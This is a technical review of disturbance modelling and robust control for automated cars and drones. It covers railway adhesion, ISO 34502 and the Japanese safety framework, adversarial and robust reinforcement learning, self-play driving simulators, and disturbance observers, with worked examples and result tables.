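Railways mostly use a single number, the adhesion coefficient, which is the largest braking force the rail can transmit divided by the train's weight. If every wheel brakes, a deceleration of 0.9 metres per second squared needs a coefficient of about 0.09, and a train at 30 metres per second stops in 500 metres. Fallen leaves crushed into a film by passing wheels can lower the coefficient to a few hundredths. At 0.03, the same train needs about 1,530 metres. No brake controller can recover the lost braking force through the wheels, so railways leave longer distances, clean the rails and drop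 sand. The European Train Control System also has a slippery-rail setting that makes the onboard computer assume weaker braking. A single coefficient doesn't show where the film lies or how far it extends, although a short patch under a few wheels reduces braking much less than a kilometre of film.

Car models usually represent friction with one coefficient, μ, which caps the total force of the tyres at μ times the load on them. ISO 8608 models road roughness with a power spectrum that falls as the inverse square of spatial frequency. It grades roads in classes, each with four times the power of the one before, and so bumps about twice as high. This spectrum is a poor model of a pothole, which is an isolated event, just as the Dryden spectrum is a poor model of a single gust.

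Crosswind models convert wind speed into a sideways force. For example, a car with a mass of 1,800 kilograms and a frontal area of 2.2 square metres, travelling at 100 km/h in a crosswind of 10 metres per second, experiences a sideways force of about 920 newtons, assuming a side-force coefficient of 0.8 at that wind angle. Without steering correction, this force would accelerate the car sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared.

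### ISO 34502 and the Japanese framework

Automated cars face too many situations for any of these formulas to cover, so the industry has turned to catalogues of disturbances. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), first released in 2020, groups disturbances by the part of the driving task they can upset. Perception disturbances stop the sensors from showing the surroundings correctly. Traffic disturbances are hazardous combinations of road layout, the car's own manoeuvre and the movements of others. Vehicle-dynamics disturbances leave the car unable to control its motion adequately even though perception and decision-making work properly.

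Japan proposed the international version, which became ISO 34502, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2022). According to METI, Japan's economy ministry, one problem was deciding which speeds and distances of other vehicles the tests should cover. The standard offers guidance for evaluating automated driving systems during development. In its annexes, ISO calls the three categories traffic-related, perception-related and vehicle control related. A later standard, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2025), covers the step from scenarios to test cases.

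The Japanese framework's perception category also covers blocked views and connectivity problems, such as an outdated digital map or a lost satellite signal. Its vehicle dynamics category separates forces on the body, such as those caused by wind or the slope of the road, from changes at the tyres, such as ice, a pothole or a puncture. For interactions between vehicles, the framework combines four road layouts with the manoeuvres of the car and of surrounding vehicles, which gives 58 feasible combinations.

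Each scenario has three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a car driving straight on between junctions while a pedestrian walks into its path. A logical scenario adds ranges for five parameters: the speeds of the car and pedestrian, the distances between them along and across the road, and the pedestrian's direction. A concrete scenario fixes every value. For example, the car travels at 10 metres per second, and the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side of the car's path, walking straight towards it at 1 metre per second. The pedestrian enters the path after 2 seconds and, if the path is 2 metres wide, leaves it after 4. If the car does not brake, it reaches the pedestrian after 3 seconds, while they are still in its path.

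We then add the other categories to this traffic scenario. We assume that the car starts to brake half a second after it detects the pedestrian.

| Added disturbance | Friction | Detection delay | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | none | 11 m |
| Slippery road | 0.3 | none | 22 m |
| Obscured sensor | 0.8 | 1 s | 21 m |
| Both | 0.3 | 1 s | 32 m |

The car avoids a collision under either disturbance alone, but under both it hits the pedestrian at about 3.4 metres per second. Heavy rain could easily cause both, so testing a catalogue's categories only one at a time would miss the collision. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association requires combined tests, with a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark.

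The framework evaluates only events that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable, following a United Nations principle on accidents. It puts unforeseeable events that a car could have avoided into a separate group, to inform later improvements. Many unmodelled disturbances belong in that group by definition. The framework also excludes flooding and disaster-level storms from its evaluation of vehicle dynamics.

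A city-wide loss of traffic signals doesn't fit neatly into the catalogue's categories. The catalogue treats a dirty or flickering signal as a perception problem, but sensors would correctly detect that a signal was dark. The 58 traffic combinations consist of road layouts and manoeuvres, so they would reflect the failure only through the unusual behaviour of other drivers.

### From a model to an operating limit

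An ODD turns such models into conditions for driving. For motorways with a design speed of 100 km/h, the Japanese framework requires stable driving with friction of at least 0.3, crosswinds below 10 metres per second, ruts up to 25 millimetres deep and curves with a radius of, for example, 460 metres. A car may use up to 75% of the available grip. Above that, the framework classes loss of control as unpreventable and requires only that the system slow down and limit the harm.

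On a flat curve of that radius, cornering at 100 km/h requires a lateral acceleration of 1.68 metres per second squared, which uses 57% of the grip available at a friction coefficient of 0.3. The crosswind calculated above raises that to 74% if it blows towards the outside of the bend, leaving less grip for ruts or braking. Most such curves are banked, which would help.

By the same arithmetic, a car that stays within 75% of its grip can take the flat curve without wind at up to 115 km/h if friction is 0.3, 94 km/h if it is 0.2 and 66 km/h if it is 0.1. If a car cannot stay stable in a wind of, say, 5 metres per second, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association expects its manufacturer to declare that wind speed as an ODD boundary.

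Several of these figures come from law or maintenance practice. Motorways operate without wind restrictions up to the 10-metre crosswind, and the ruts are those below the threshold for repair. The disturbance set therefore relies on a road authority noticing the wind or the rut and acting in time. Legal limits can also be looser than a car needs. In the framework, roads close when visibility falls below 50 metres, but with a sensing range of 50 metres, friction of 0.3 and a reaction time of half a second, a car must stay below about 57 km/h to be able to stop within that range.

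The system must also be able to detect whether it is still inside its ODD, which is hard when the ODD is defined by a phrase like "heavy rain". Meteorologists measure rain in millimetres per hour with a stationary gauge that collects water for minutes. A rain sensor behind a moving windscreen measures something different, because the windscreen hits extra drops and catches spray from lorries. The rate of rainfall also doesn't determine the danger, since the same shower may drain off one stretch of road and lie centimetres deep on the next. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association therefore wants rain described by its physical effects, such as weaker sensor signals and lower friction.

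Some of those effects are harder to measure than others. A car can estimate its sensors' current range from the distance at which it first detects lane markings or other vehicles. Friction is harder to estimate because, in gentle driving, a tyre produces nearly the same force on dry and slippery roads. The difference appears near the limit of grip, so the car can estimate friction reliably only by using most of the available grip. Air temperature, wiper speed and reports from cars ahead give indirect clues, but these can be wrong about the next 50 metres of road.

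### Data, and the conditions they miss

Developers take parameter ranges for traffic scenarios from roadside observation, recorded drives, accident databases and maps. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has compared its catalogue with German, American and Japanese accident data to look for omissions. It also warns that public driving data consist mainly of images and trajectories, which often do not show why a sensor failed or a car slid. Accident records are also biased because most describe the mistakes of human drivers. They leave out situations that people handle without trouble but in which a learned controller may fail.

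Rare conditions are the hardest to model. A gust that occurs once in 70,000 flight hours is still recorded regularly across a large fleet of instrumented airliners that all measure the same quantity. Cars have no comparable record of road friction. Where there are too few measurements, engineers extrapolate from a fitted curve, so that part of the model depends more on the curve's assumed shape than on data.

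Treating correlated conditions as independent causes errors even when each condition is well measured. Suppose heavy rain falls 1% of the time and a junction's signals are out 0.01% of the time. If these were independent, they would coincide one-millionth of the time. But if storms cause half of the outages, they coincide 50 times as often. A developer who multiplied the separate probabilities might drop the combination from the tests as negligible.

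Correlation can also have the opposite effect. For wing-mounted engines, the American rule combines a vertical and a sideways gust, and the FAA reduces both by a further 15% beyond what Gaussian turbulence would imply, because severe gusts do not follow that distribution. The correction comes from a research aircraft equipped to measure both directions at once, and could not have been derived from separate records of vertical and sideways gusts.

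Conditions also change after the data are collected. Road surfaces wear smooth, new buildings redirect the wind, and lane closures make maps wrong. Catalogues also change as gaps are found. The Japanese catalogue covered only motorways until 2023 and gained its pedestrian scenarios in 2026. It provides for manufacturers to analyse incidents in service and use the findings in design, but this helps only after a vehicle has encountered a new, unmodelled disturbance.

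## Training a controller against disturbances

Engineers who have a disturbance model can build it into the simulator and train the controller against it. Methods differ mainly in how they pick disturbances and score the results.

### Averages and worst cases

Domain randomisation is the simplest method. At the start of each simulated drive, called an episode, the program draws new conditions, such as the car's mass, the road's friction and the wind, from ranges that the designer chose. After a batch of episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average reward. If P stands for the conditions and R(π, P) for the total reward of policy π under them, the objective is

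maximise over π: E_P[R(π, P)].

When a controller is trained to maximise average reward, frequent small gains can outweigh a rare disaster. Suppose a car can take a bend fast or slowly and cannot tell whether the road is icy. The reward for going fast is 10 on a dry road and −100 on ice, where the car crashes, while the reward for going slowly is 7 on both. If 1% of the training episodes are icy, the fast policy averages 8.9 and training favours it. At 3%, it averages 6.7 and training favours the slow policy. The policy the car learns therefore depends on the designer's guess about how common ice is.

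One remedy is to score a policy by its average over only the worst episodes. With ice in 1% of episodes, the fast policy averages −1 over the worst tenth and the slow one averages 7. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues prefer this kind of objective in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), because a plain average relies on the designer knowing the distribution of conditions.

Robust Markov decision processes go all the way to the worst case. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement-learning problem, with states s, actions a, rewards r and a probability P(s′|s, a) of each next state s′. The robust version replaces P with a set of possible P's and maximises the return under the worst of them:

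maximise over π: min_P R(π, P).

The car now takes the bend slowly because the set includes ice, however rarely ice occurs. If the designer adds a patch so slippery that the car crashes even when driving slowly, both speeds score −100, and the best policy is to stop before the bend and score 0.

For a small number of states, a computer can solve the problem by repeating one calculation until the values V settle:

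V(s) = max_a min_P [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)].

The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. In its usual form, this calculation picks the worst P separately for every state and action, as if the road could turn icy whenever the car braked and dry whenever a dry road did more harm. The resulting policy can be more cautious than any real road requires. The table of values also grows quickly, reaching a trillion entries for a drone described by 12 numbers at ten levels each, so researchers working on vehicles look for approximations.

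### A second learner that pushes back

Adversarial training approximates the worst-case disturbance by training a second network to produce it. In RARL, the method of Pinto and colleagues, one network controls the robot while another, the adversary, applies forces at chosen points on the robot's body, up to a fixed limit. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's. Training improves the controller over many episodes with the adversary fixed, then improves the adversary with the controller fixed, and repeats. The objective is max over π, min over ν, of R(π, ν), where π is the controller's policy, ν is the adversary's, and R is the controller's reward. If the force limit is zero, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

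Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated machines, including a pendulum on a cart and several walking or hopping robots, with 50 training runs for each task. Without a disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on a two-legged runner and 5,854 on a walker, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for ordinary training. The two methods scored about the same on the other three tasks. In the more relevant test, the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground after training. The RARL policies kept more of their reward in most combinations, although they had trained only against forces.

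The paper's explanation is that an error in the model acts like an extra force. High friction, for instance, resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes motion. But the adversary can imitate a change only if it is allowed to push hard enough. When the friction coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.3, a 1,800-kilogram car loses up to about 8,800 newtons of braking force. The 10-metre-per-second crosswind in the earlier example pushed the same car with 920 newtons, and an adversary limited to forces of that size could not imitate the effect of ice.

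The baseline policies were trained without disturbances, so the results do not show whether training against a learned adversary works better than training with random pushes of the same strength.

Early evidence for driving is mixed. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used an adversary that disturbs a simulated car's acceleration and steering. When a new adversary was trained against the finished policies, those trained with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) earned rewards similar to the baseline's. Policies failed less often if they came from games in which the adversary's reward was not the exact opposite of the controller's.

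### Bounding the worst-case gain

Robust control has a more precise measure of the worst case. Let y(k) be a quantity that should stay small, such as the car's offset, and w(k) the disturbance. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squares over time. Starting from rest, the worst-case gain G is given by

G² = sup over w ≠ 0 of Σ y(k)² / Σ w(k)²,

where "sup" is the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. H-infinity control looks for a controller that keeps G below a chosen limit η.

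The lane-keeping car that corrects half of its offset at each step has a worst-case gain of 2. A long, steady push comes arbitrarily close to this gain because it drives the offset towards twice the push. A push that reverses direction at every step produces offsets only two-thirds its size. Correcting 80% of the offset lowers the worst-case gain to 1.25, and correcting all of it lowers the gain to 1. These figures assume unlimited steering. With the earlier limit of 1 metre per step, any push stronger than that makes the offset grow for as long as the push lasts, so the worst-case gain is infinite for every policy.

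The condition G ≤ η can also be described as a game against an adversary that chooses the disturbance. The condition holds if Σ(y² − η²w²) is never positive, whatever the disturbance. The adversary tries to make this sum as large as possible. The sum rises with the squared offset y² but falls by η² for every unit of squared push w², so the adversary has to apply its force where it does the most harm.

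*Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (Lee and Lee, 2025) trains a controller and an adversary on this game, raising η while the adversary is ahead and lowering it otherwise. The controller flew a simulated Crazyflie, a 27-gram drone, along three paths in random wind. On the first path, in wind of up to 20 metres per second, it averaged 0.22 metres from the target, compared with 0.37 for the best of four standard methods. In wind of up to 5 metres per second, that method was closer, at 0.13 metres against 0.17.

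The four standard methods were trained only in weak wind of up to 5 metres per second, because training in stronger wind produced unusable policies. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the game from that of the wind range used in training. Lee and Lee also report an "H-infinity norm", but they compute it as an average over 500 test flights, and an average cannot bound a worst case. On the first path in the strongest wind, this average was higher for their controller (140) than for two of the standard ones (77 and 88).

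A year later, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, removed the price η² and made the ratio itself the objective. If J₁ is the expected total cost and J₂ the expected total squared push, the adversary maximises J₁/J₂, which is equivalent to maximising ln J₁ − ln J₂. It follows the gradient

∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂,

so it pushes harder only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared push. On a linear plant that starts at rest, doubling the push quadruples both, and the adversary gains nothing from extra force. It can only improve its timing. Taken literally, the ratio also rewards an adversary for doing almost nothing when the plant starts slightly off balance, because J₂ then approaches zero while J₁ does not. In practice, the training program adds 1 to each denominator, which weakens that incentive.

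Lee and Lee tested the method on a cart that balances a two-link pole, with 20 training runs per method. For evaluation, they replaced the adversary with a steady sideways force. With a force of 4, inside the adversary's training limit of 5, the pole fell in 8% of episodes, against 54–100% for five other methods, including RARL and domain randomisation. Most of this advantage disappeared with a force of 6, outside the limit, when the pole fell in 78% of episodes, against 87–100% for the other methods.

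A sixth baseline trained with random pushes and no adversary, a comparison missing from the original RARL work. For forces up to 2, it did better than all the other baselines, including RARL. The ratio method still had a much lower cost (0.62 against 2.54 at a force of 2), so on this task a learned adversary with the right objective was more useful than random pushes alone. Lee and Lee claim no formal bound, because their ratio describes one trained adversary and not the worst possible disturbance.

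### Pushes computed in advance

Another way to obtain a strong adversary is to calculate it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats control as a game against the disturbance and computes a value for every state. This value shows whether the controller can still reach its target whatever the disturbance does within its limits. The worst push in a given state is the one that moves the value fastest in the wrong direction. This is a full push away from the centre for the lane-keeping car, but for a tumbling drone it depends on the tilt and spin at that moment.

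Computing disturbances with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability requires a grid over all states. At 40 points per dimension, six dimensions take about 4 billion points and twelve take more than 10¹⁹, so six is roughly the practical limit. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances*, therefore compute the disturbances from a six-dimensional model of a drone's rotation and apply them while training the controller on a twelve-dimensional model. They prepare disturbances at 21 strengths, from zero to twice the drone's own control torque, and gradually shift towards the stronger ones during training.

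The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the simulated drone flew before crashing.

| Training method | Computed worst-case pushes | Random pushes | Constant push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability-guided | 702 | 901 | 677 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 287 | 968 | 638 |
| RARL | 253 | 738 | 313 |
| Several learned adversaries | 257 | 802 | 675 |

The large advantage is in the first column, where the pushes came from the same source as in training. Under random pushes, the policy that had never trained against an adversary flew longest. Each figure comes from 30 flights across three training runs, with standard deviations of up to 474 steps, so the small differences under a constant push mean little.

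Hu and colleagues also tested their policy in a pursuit game between two small wheeled robots, where the robot being chased served as the disturbance. Their policy caught a computer-steered opponent in six of seven games, compared with four for a policy trained with RARL and five for one trained against several adversaries. Against a human operator, the figures were four, two and three. All the games began from positions where perfect play guarantees a capture, so every miss was a failure of the policy. Seven games are too few to rank the methods, and a fleeing robot does not represent wind well.

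### When the adversary spoils the training

A controller learns little from an adversary that always wins. If the car leaves its lane under every policy, the rewards hardly differ and so don't show which steering was better. Pinto and colleagues warn of this problem, and it probably affected the standard methods in Lee and Lee's strong wind. The remedies are to limit the adversary's force, penalise its use, or start with a weak adversary, as in the reachability work. Even with these remedies, alternating training may not converge. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that RARL can fail to converge on a linear plant with quadratic costs, which is one of the simplest cases in control theory.

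Training against a strong adversary can also worsen performance when there is no disturbance. One baseline in *Taming the Adversary* replaced the controller's command with the adversary's in a tenth of the steps, and another mixed 10% of the adversary's command into every step. On a cart with a single pole and no disturbance, their costs were 4.2 and 8.2, compared with 0.6 for ordinary training. A car with the same fault would be slower and less comfortable than necessary whenever there was no disturbance, and its developer would be tempted to weaken the adversary again.

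A controller trained against one adversary may learn to beat only that adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains against a group of adversaries and updates only the most harmful ones. To test each finished policy, it freezes the policy and trains a new adversary against it. The group method did well in this test, while robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) handled simple noise on its commands better than it handled a trained adversary. Updating every adversary in the group worked badly, even when the policy was tested against the worst adversary from the training group.

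### Disturbances of another kind

*Taming the Adversary* uses a single-pole cart to test each method against a different kind of disturbance from the one it was trained on. This is a harder test than a push stronger than those in training. The figures are costs averaged over 20 training runs, so lower is better.

| Trained against | No disturbance | Steady push | Worst change of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
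| Nothing | 0.6 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 0.8 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Random pushes | 1.5 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Learned adversary (RARL) | 0.6 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Learned adversary (ratio) | 1.9 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

Controllers trained on random masses performed best when the mass changed and worst under a push. Training on random pushes gave the worst performance when the mass changed and did not help even against a steady push. The exact ranking is uncertain because results varied widely between training runs and the ratio method's differences from the best baselines were not statistically significant. But a developer who tested only the kind of disturbance used in training would not have seen how poorly these controllers handled other kinds.

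Transfer was better on the two-link pole. The ratio method, trained only against pushes, had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of link masses. In the ninth, with a heavy upper link on a light lower one, its cost was 6.2, compared with 1.7 for the best baseline.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared test bed of more than 60 simulated tasks, mostly for robots. It can disturb what the controller observes, the commands the controller sends or the system it controls. The disturbance may be random noise, a deliberate attack, a change in the robot's body or a change in its surroundings. Users choose whether the disturbance is present during training or only during testing.

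In the first experiments, the performance of a running robot trained with ordinary reinforcement learning fell quickly as noise on its observations or commands increased. It fell further when the robot had not been trained with that noise. In another experiment, a language model chose the errors in the robot's observations. These errors did more damage than uniform noise from the same range, so the size of a disturbance was not enough to predict its effect.

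For algorithms designed to be robust, the main experiments are less informative about unmodelled disturbances, because Gu and colleagues included the disturbance in training as well as testing. One of these algorithms still did much worse with changing gravity and wind than in steady conditions. The benchmark could be used to test controllers on a kind of disturbance entirely absent from training, which is the experiment that would matter most for a vehicle.

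### Self-play driving and generated scenes

Car developers have varied training conditions on a much larger scale, mainly by varying the traffic. In self-play, copies of one policy drive many or all of the cars in a simulated town, each with its own destination and reward, and the policy learns from all of them. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy. Unlike the adversary in RARL, the other cars are not rewarded for causing a crash.

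Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy at Apple on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. The simulated vehicles vary in characteristics such as turning radius and in how closely they follow traffic law. The policy trained without any human driving data, yet it set the best scores on three independent benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers. Earlier record holders had each trained specifically for one benchmark. This is good evidence that training in varied simulated traffic can prepare a policy for unfamiliar traffic.

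The best-known result is weaker evidence of real-world reliability than it appears. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives the corresponding distance as more than 3 million kilometres and describes the test as self-play, meaning the policy shared the road with copies of itself. Human drivers are less predictable to the policy than its copies are, and they may also find its behaviour harder to predict. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play policies on real roads.

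Later attempts have had mixed results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach for eventual use in Tartu, Estonia, but did not match its performance. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among other simulated traffic and found no consistent advantage for self-play, even though the self-play policies had twice as many training updates.

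Little of the training in Gigaflow concerns wind, ice or dirty sensors. *SHRED* (2026) points out that all vehicles in the simulator share one set of equations of motion, a "bicycle" model that merges the left and right wheels. The usual simple form of this model has no tyre slip. The policy also receives exact positions and speeds from the simulator, which, according to *Pictura* (2026), hardly any onboard sensor could supply. Billions of kilometres in this simulator include no skids or spray, and they include unlit traffic signals only if a programmer has added that state.

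Newer simulators address sensing. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies on simple rendered images and argues that robust driving does not require photorealism, as long as the images preserve the information needed for planning. That may be true for the positions of lanes and cars, but it is doubtful for disturbances that mainly affect appearance, such as glare or a reflection in standing water.

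Developers also use generative models, such as Waymo's 2026 world model, to produce extreme scenes that their cars have rarely or never recorded. To show that training on realistic video of a flooded street makes a car safer, they would need to train the same policy with and without such scenes and test both versions in real floods. The images leave out the forces on the car. Unless another model simulates the water's drag and the loss of grip, the policy may learn to recognise a flood but still control the car as if the brakes worked normally.

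The problem of the unbeatable adversary also arises in scene generation. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) mentions work in which a teacher policy learns to create traffic situations that are difficult but solvable. A scene in which every action leads to a crash is useless for training, though it may help someone decide where the car should not drive.

### Does breadth make a controller robust in general?

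The best argument for training on a wide range of disturbances is that many of them lead to the same few problems. A gust, a pothole and a shove may all leave a car at an angle and half a metre off centre, and a policy that can recover from that position does not need information about the cause. This would explain why RARL's pushes helped with changes of mass, and why Ilie and colleagues' racing practice helped a policy recover from skids that were not in its training. It also fits Huang's finding that drones trained in very different winds flew about equally well in all of them.

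The argument works less well when a disturbance changes what the commands do. Suppose the lane-keeping car trains against every possible push in a simulator whose camera has no delay. It learns to correct the whole offset at once, since that gives the lowest worst-case gain. In a real car, the camera may be one step late. A single gust that pushes the car 40 centimetres off centre then makes it swing indefinitely between 40 centimetres left and 40 centimetres right. The original policy, which corrected only half the offset and is worse against every steady push, settles after the same gust. A few training episodes with a delayed camera would have revealed the problem, but more pushes would not have.

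In Venkataraman and Seiler's experiments on Doyle's plant, varying the plant also worked better for stability than strengthening the disturbance. For a car, useful breadth in training therefore means varying the kinds of disturbance, including grip, delay, sensor errors and actuator response. Driving more kilometres with the same physics adds little of this variety. Developers can check how well the training prepares a controller for a new kind of disturbance by leaving one kind out and testing on it, then repeating this for each kind. Even a perfect result would not show that the controller can handle kinds of disturbance missing from the developers' list.

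## Estimating and cancelling disturbances during operation

Training prepares a controller for disturbances that people anticipated. A disturbance observer can also estimate unanticipated ones while the vehicle is moving, because it treats the whole difference between predicted and measured motion as the current disturbance, whatever its cause.

### An observer for the lane-keeping car

In the lane example, where x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), the computer at step k has the last two offsets and the last correction, so it can solve for the last push:

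ŵ(k) = x(k) − x(k−1) − u(k−1).

The new policy still corrects half of the offset and also subtracts the disturbance estimate ŵ(k): u(k) = −0.5x(k) − ŵ(k).

Suppose a constant push of 0.4 metres per step begins while the car is centred. After one step the car is 0.4 metres off centre, but the model predicted an offset of zero, so ŵ is 0.4. The next correction is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 metres, which leaves the car 0.2 metres off centre, and the offset then halves at every step. The old policy would have settled 0.8 metres off centre.

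The new policy still cannot cancel a push that exceeds the steering's control authority of 1 metre. Under a push of 1.2, the car leaves its lane even though the estimate is exactly right. Under a push of 0.8, the policy at first requests a correction of 1.2 metres but the steering delivers only 1, so the offset runs 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1. The observer also has to use the correction that the steering delivered. If it uses the requested one, it counts the shortfall as extra push, and the car in the 0.8 case swings 20 centimetres past the centre.

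The estimate is one step old. If a push of 0.3 changes sign at every step, the policy subtracts the previous push, which has the opposite sign, and so adds to the new one. This doubles the error from 0.2 to 0.4 metres. More generally, the car responds to w(k) − w(k−1), the change in the push. For a push that rises and falls regularly, the observer reduces the error if a full cycle takes more than six steps and increases it if a cycle takes fewer. Averaging each new estimate equally with the old one reduces the error under the alternating push to 0.27 metres, but the car takes longer to recover from a constant push.

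The guarantee now assumes a limit on how fast the push changes, rather than on its size. If the push never changes by more than δ per step and the steering has enough authority, the car ends up within 2δ of the centre. For example, a push that grows to 0.8 metres in steps of 0.05 metres moves the car at most 0.1 metres off centre, where the old policy allowed 1.6 metres.

| Situation | Without observer | With observer |
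|---|---|---|
| Constant push of 0.8 m | settles 1.6 m off | returns to centre |
| Push of 0.3 m, alternating | 0.2 m off | 0.4 m off |
| Push of 0.4 m, steering half as effective | settles 1.6 m off | returns to centre |
| Steering twice as effective as modelled | stable | unstable |
| Offset measured one step late | stable | unstable |

The last two rows show a drawback of the observer, which is that it makes the car react more strongly to every movement the model failed to predict, including movements caused by the car's own steering. It lowers the steering effectiveness that the loop can tolerate from four times the modelled value to 1.6 times. Adding the delay to the observer's equation restores stability in the last row, but only if the engineer knows about the delay. The observer cannot detect a constant error in the camera's position, because the error cancels out of x(k) − x(k−1).

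### Learned wind models on drones

A disturbance observer can respond only after a prediction error appears. A learned model can reduce this delay if it predicts part of the disturbance from the vehicle's own state.

Neural-Fly, which O'Connell, Shi and colleagues published in 2022, is the best-known early example. They wrote the aerodynamic force on a drone as a sum, a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x) + …, where x is the drone's state. A neural network trained on 12 minutes of flight in several winds supplies the functions φ, which then stay fixed. During flight, an adaptive law adjusts only the coefficients a. Estimating a few coefficients takes far less data than retraining a whole network, so they can follow the wind as it changes. In wind-tunnel tests with winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, about twice the strongest in training, a drone kept to its path more closely than with conventional adaptive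 controllers. They also proved that the error shrinks to a residue, whose size depends on how well the functions φ fit the true force and how fast the coefficients have to change. The residue includes the effect of any disturbance that no combination of the φ's can represent.

In *Neural-ESO*, Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) run a conventional extended state observer alongside the network to estimate position, velocity and disturbance. The observer predicts the position from the model and corrects all three estimates in proportion to the difference between the predicted and measured positions. A single setting, the bandwidth ω, determines how strong the corrections are. According to the observer's equations, the estimate of a steadily rising disturbance lags by 3/ω seconds, or 0.3 seconds at 10 radians per second. Raising ω shortens the lag but lets in more sensor noise.

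The network learns from disturbance estimates that the observer recorded on earlier flights. It then uses the drone's motion, thrust and tilt to predict the disturbance. The observer estimates only the part that the network did not predict, and the controller cancels the sum of the prediction and the estimate.

The team tested this on a real drone indoors, using a motion-capture system to track its position. The network had learned only from landings on flat ground, where the air trapped under the rotors pushes the drone up. The table gives the average altitude error in centimetres for flat-ground landings, landings beside a slope, and fast flight close to the ground.

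| Controller | Flat landing | Near a slope | Fast, low flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alone | 10.95 | not reported | 4.08 |
| Feedback and network | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| Feedback and observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| All three | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |
| All three, retrained | not reported | not reported | 0.89 |

The combination performed best only in the conditions the network had trained on, and the plain observer did better in all others. In fast flight, using the network alone was worse than using no network. The paper says that the combination still beat feedback alone there, but 4.09 against 4.08 is a tie. The combination stayed in the air, whereas an earlier design that replaced the observer with a network could not complete the flight. Retraining the network on 30 seconds of data from the new conditions then gave the lowest error of all, but this was done between flights, not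 while the drone flew. Each figure comes from five landings or laps, and on the slope the combination's standard deviation was larger than its mean.

Zhang and colleagues also limit how much the network's output can change for a given change in its inputs. Halving this limit reduced the error near the slope to 0.63 centimetres, matching the plain observer, but raised the error on flat ground from 0.37 to 0.71 centimetres. A developer who does not know the operating conditions in advance has to choose between lower error near slopes and lower error on flat ground.

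The cap also makes the proof possible. The proof assumes that neither the disturbance nor the command changes faster than some fixed rate, and that the target path is smooth. With suitable gains, the errors then end up within a fixed distance of zero, and that distance grows with the permitted rate. A sharp-edged gust breaks the assumption about the disturbance. The drone's software enforces the limit on the command by clipping sudden changes, which a strong gust would trigger, but the error equation in the proof describes a drone that carries out the command unclipped.

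Some proofs of this type would hold even for a network that had learned nothing. *Learning-Based Control of a Single-DOF Aero System* (da Silva Lima and Bessa, 2026) adds a learned compensator to a conventional controller for a simulated rotor rig that tilts about one axis. The proof requires only that the disturbance and the network's output are bounded, so random outputs within the paper's limit of ±10 would also satisfy it. With the controller gain of 3, an output of 10 in the wrong direction could by itself tilt the rig 1.1 radians (64 degrees) from its target, when the rig is supposed to swing 45 degrees each way. The evidence for the learned part comes from the simulations, in which the compensator reduced the error across 100 runs and coped with an oscillating disturbance that it had not trained on.

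### An observer inside an end-to-end driver

DIVA applies this idea to cars. *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests it only in the CARLA driving simulator. A network turns camera and lidar data into a route and a target speed, and a learned controller then sets throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second. An observer predicts the car's speed and rate of turn from a vehicle model and attributes the prediction errors to a steering bias and an unexplained forward acceleration.

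DIVA passes these estimates to the learned controller as extra inputs instead of subtracting them from the command, and the controller learns in training how to use them. Half of the training samples used the standard car, and the rest had random changes in mass, steering, engine, brakes and grip. The training program withheld the estimates in 30% of cases so that the controller would also work before the observer had settled.

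Comparing a car's expected and measured acceleration does not identify the cause of the difference. A car that is 20% heavier than its controller assumes, and should be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, falls short by 0.33, as it would on a 3.4% uphill gradient. At a steady speed, the effect of the extra mass almost disappears, while that of the gradient remains. The estimate is therefore good enough to correct the car's current motion, but a poor guide to how the same car will brake.

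In one test, the team added a steering bias of 10% of the full range, slightly more than the largest bias in training. The estimate converged within 0.25 seconds, and DIVA kept the vehicle in its lane. With the same network but no estimate, the vehicle left the road and hit roadside structures. On 16 routes without traffic, DIVA had the smallest sideways error in every condition tested, including changes in mass.

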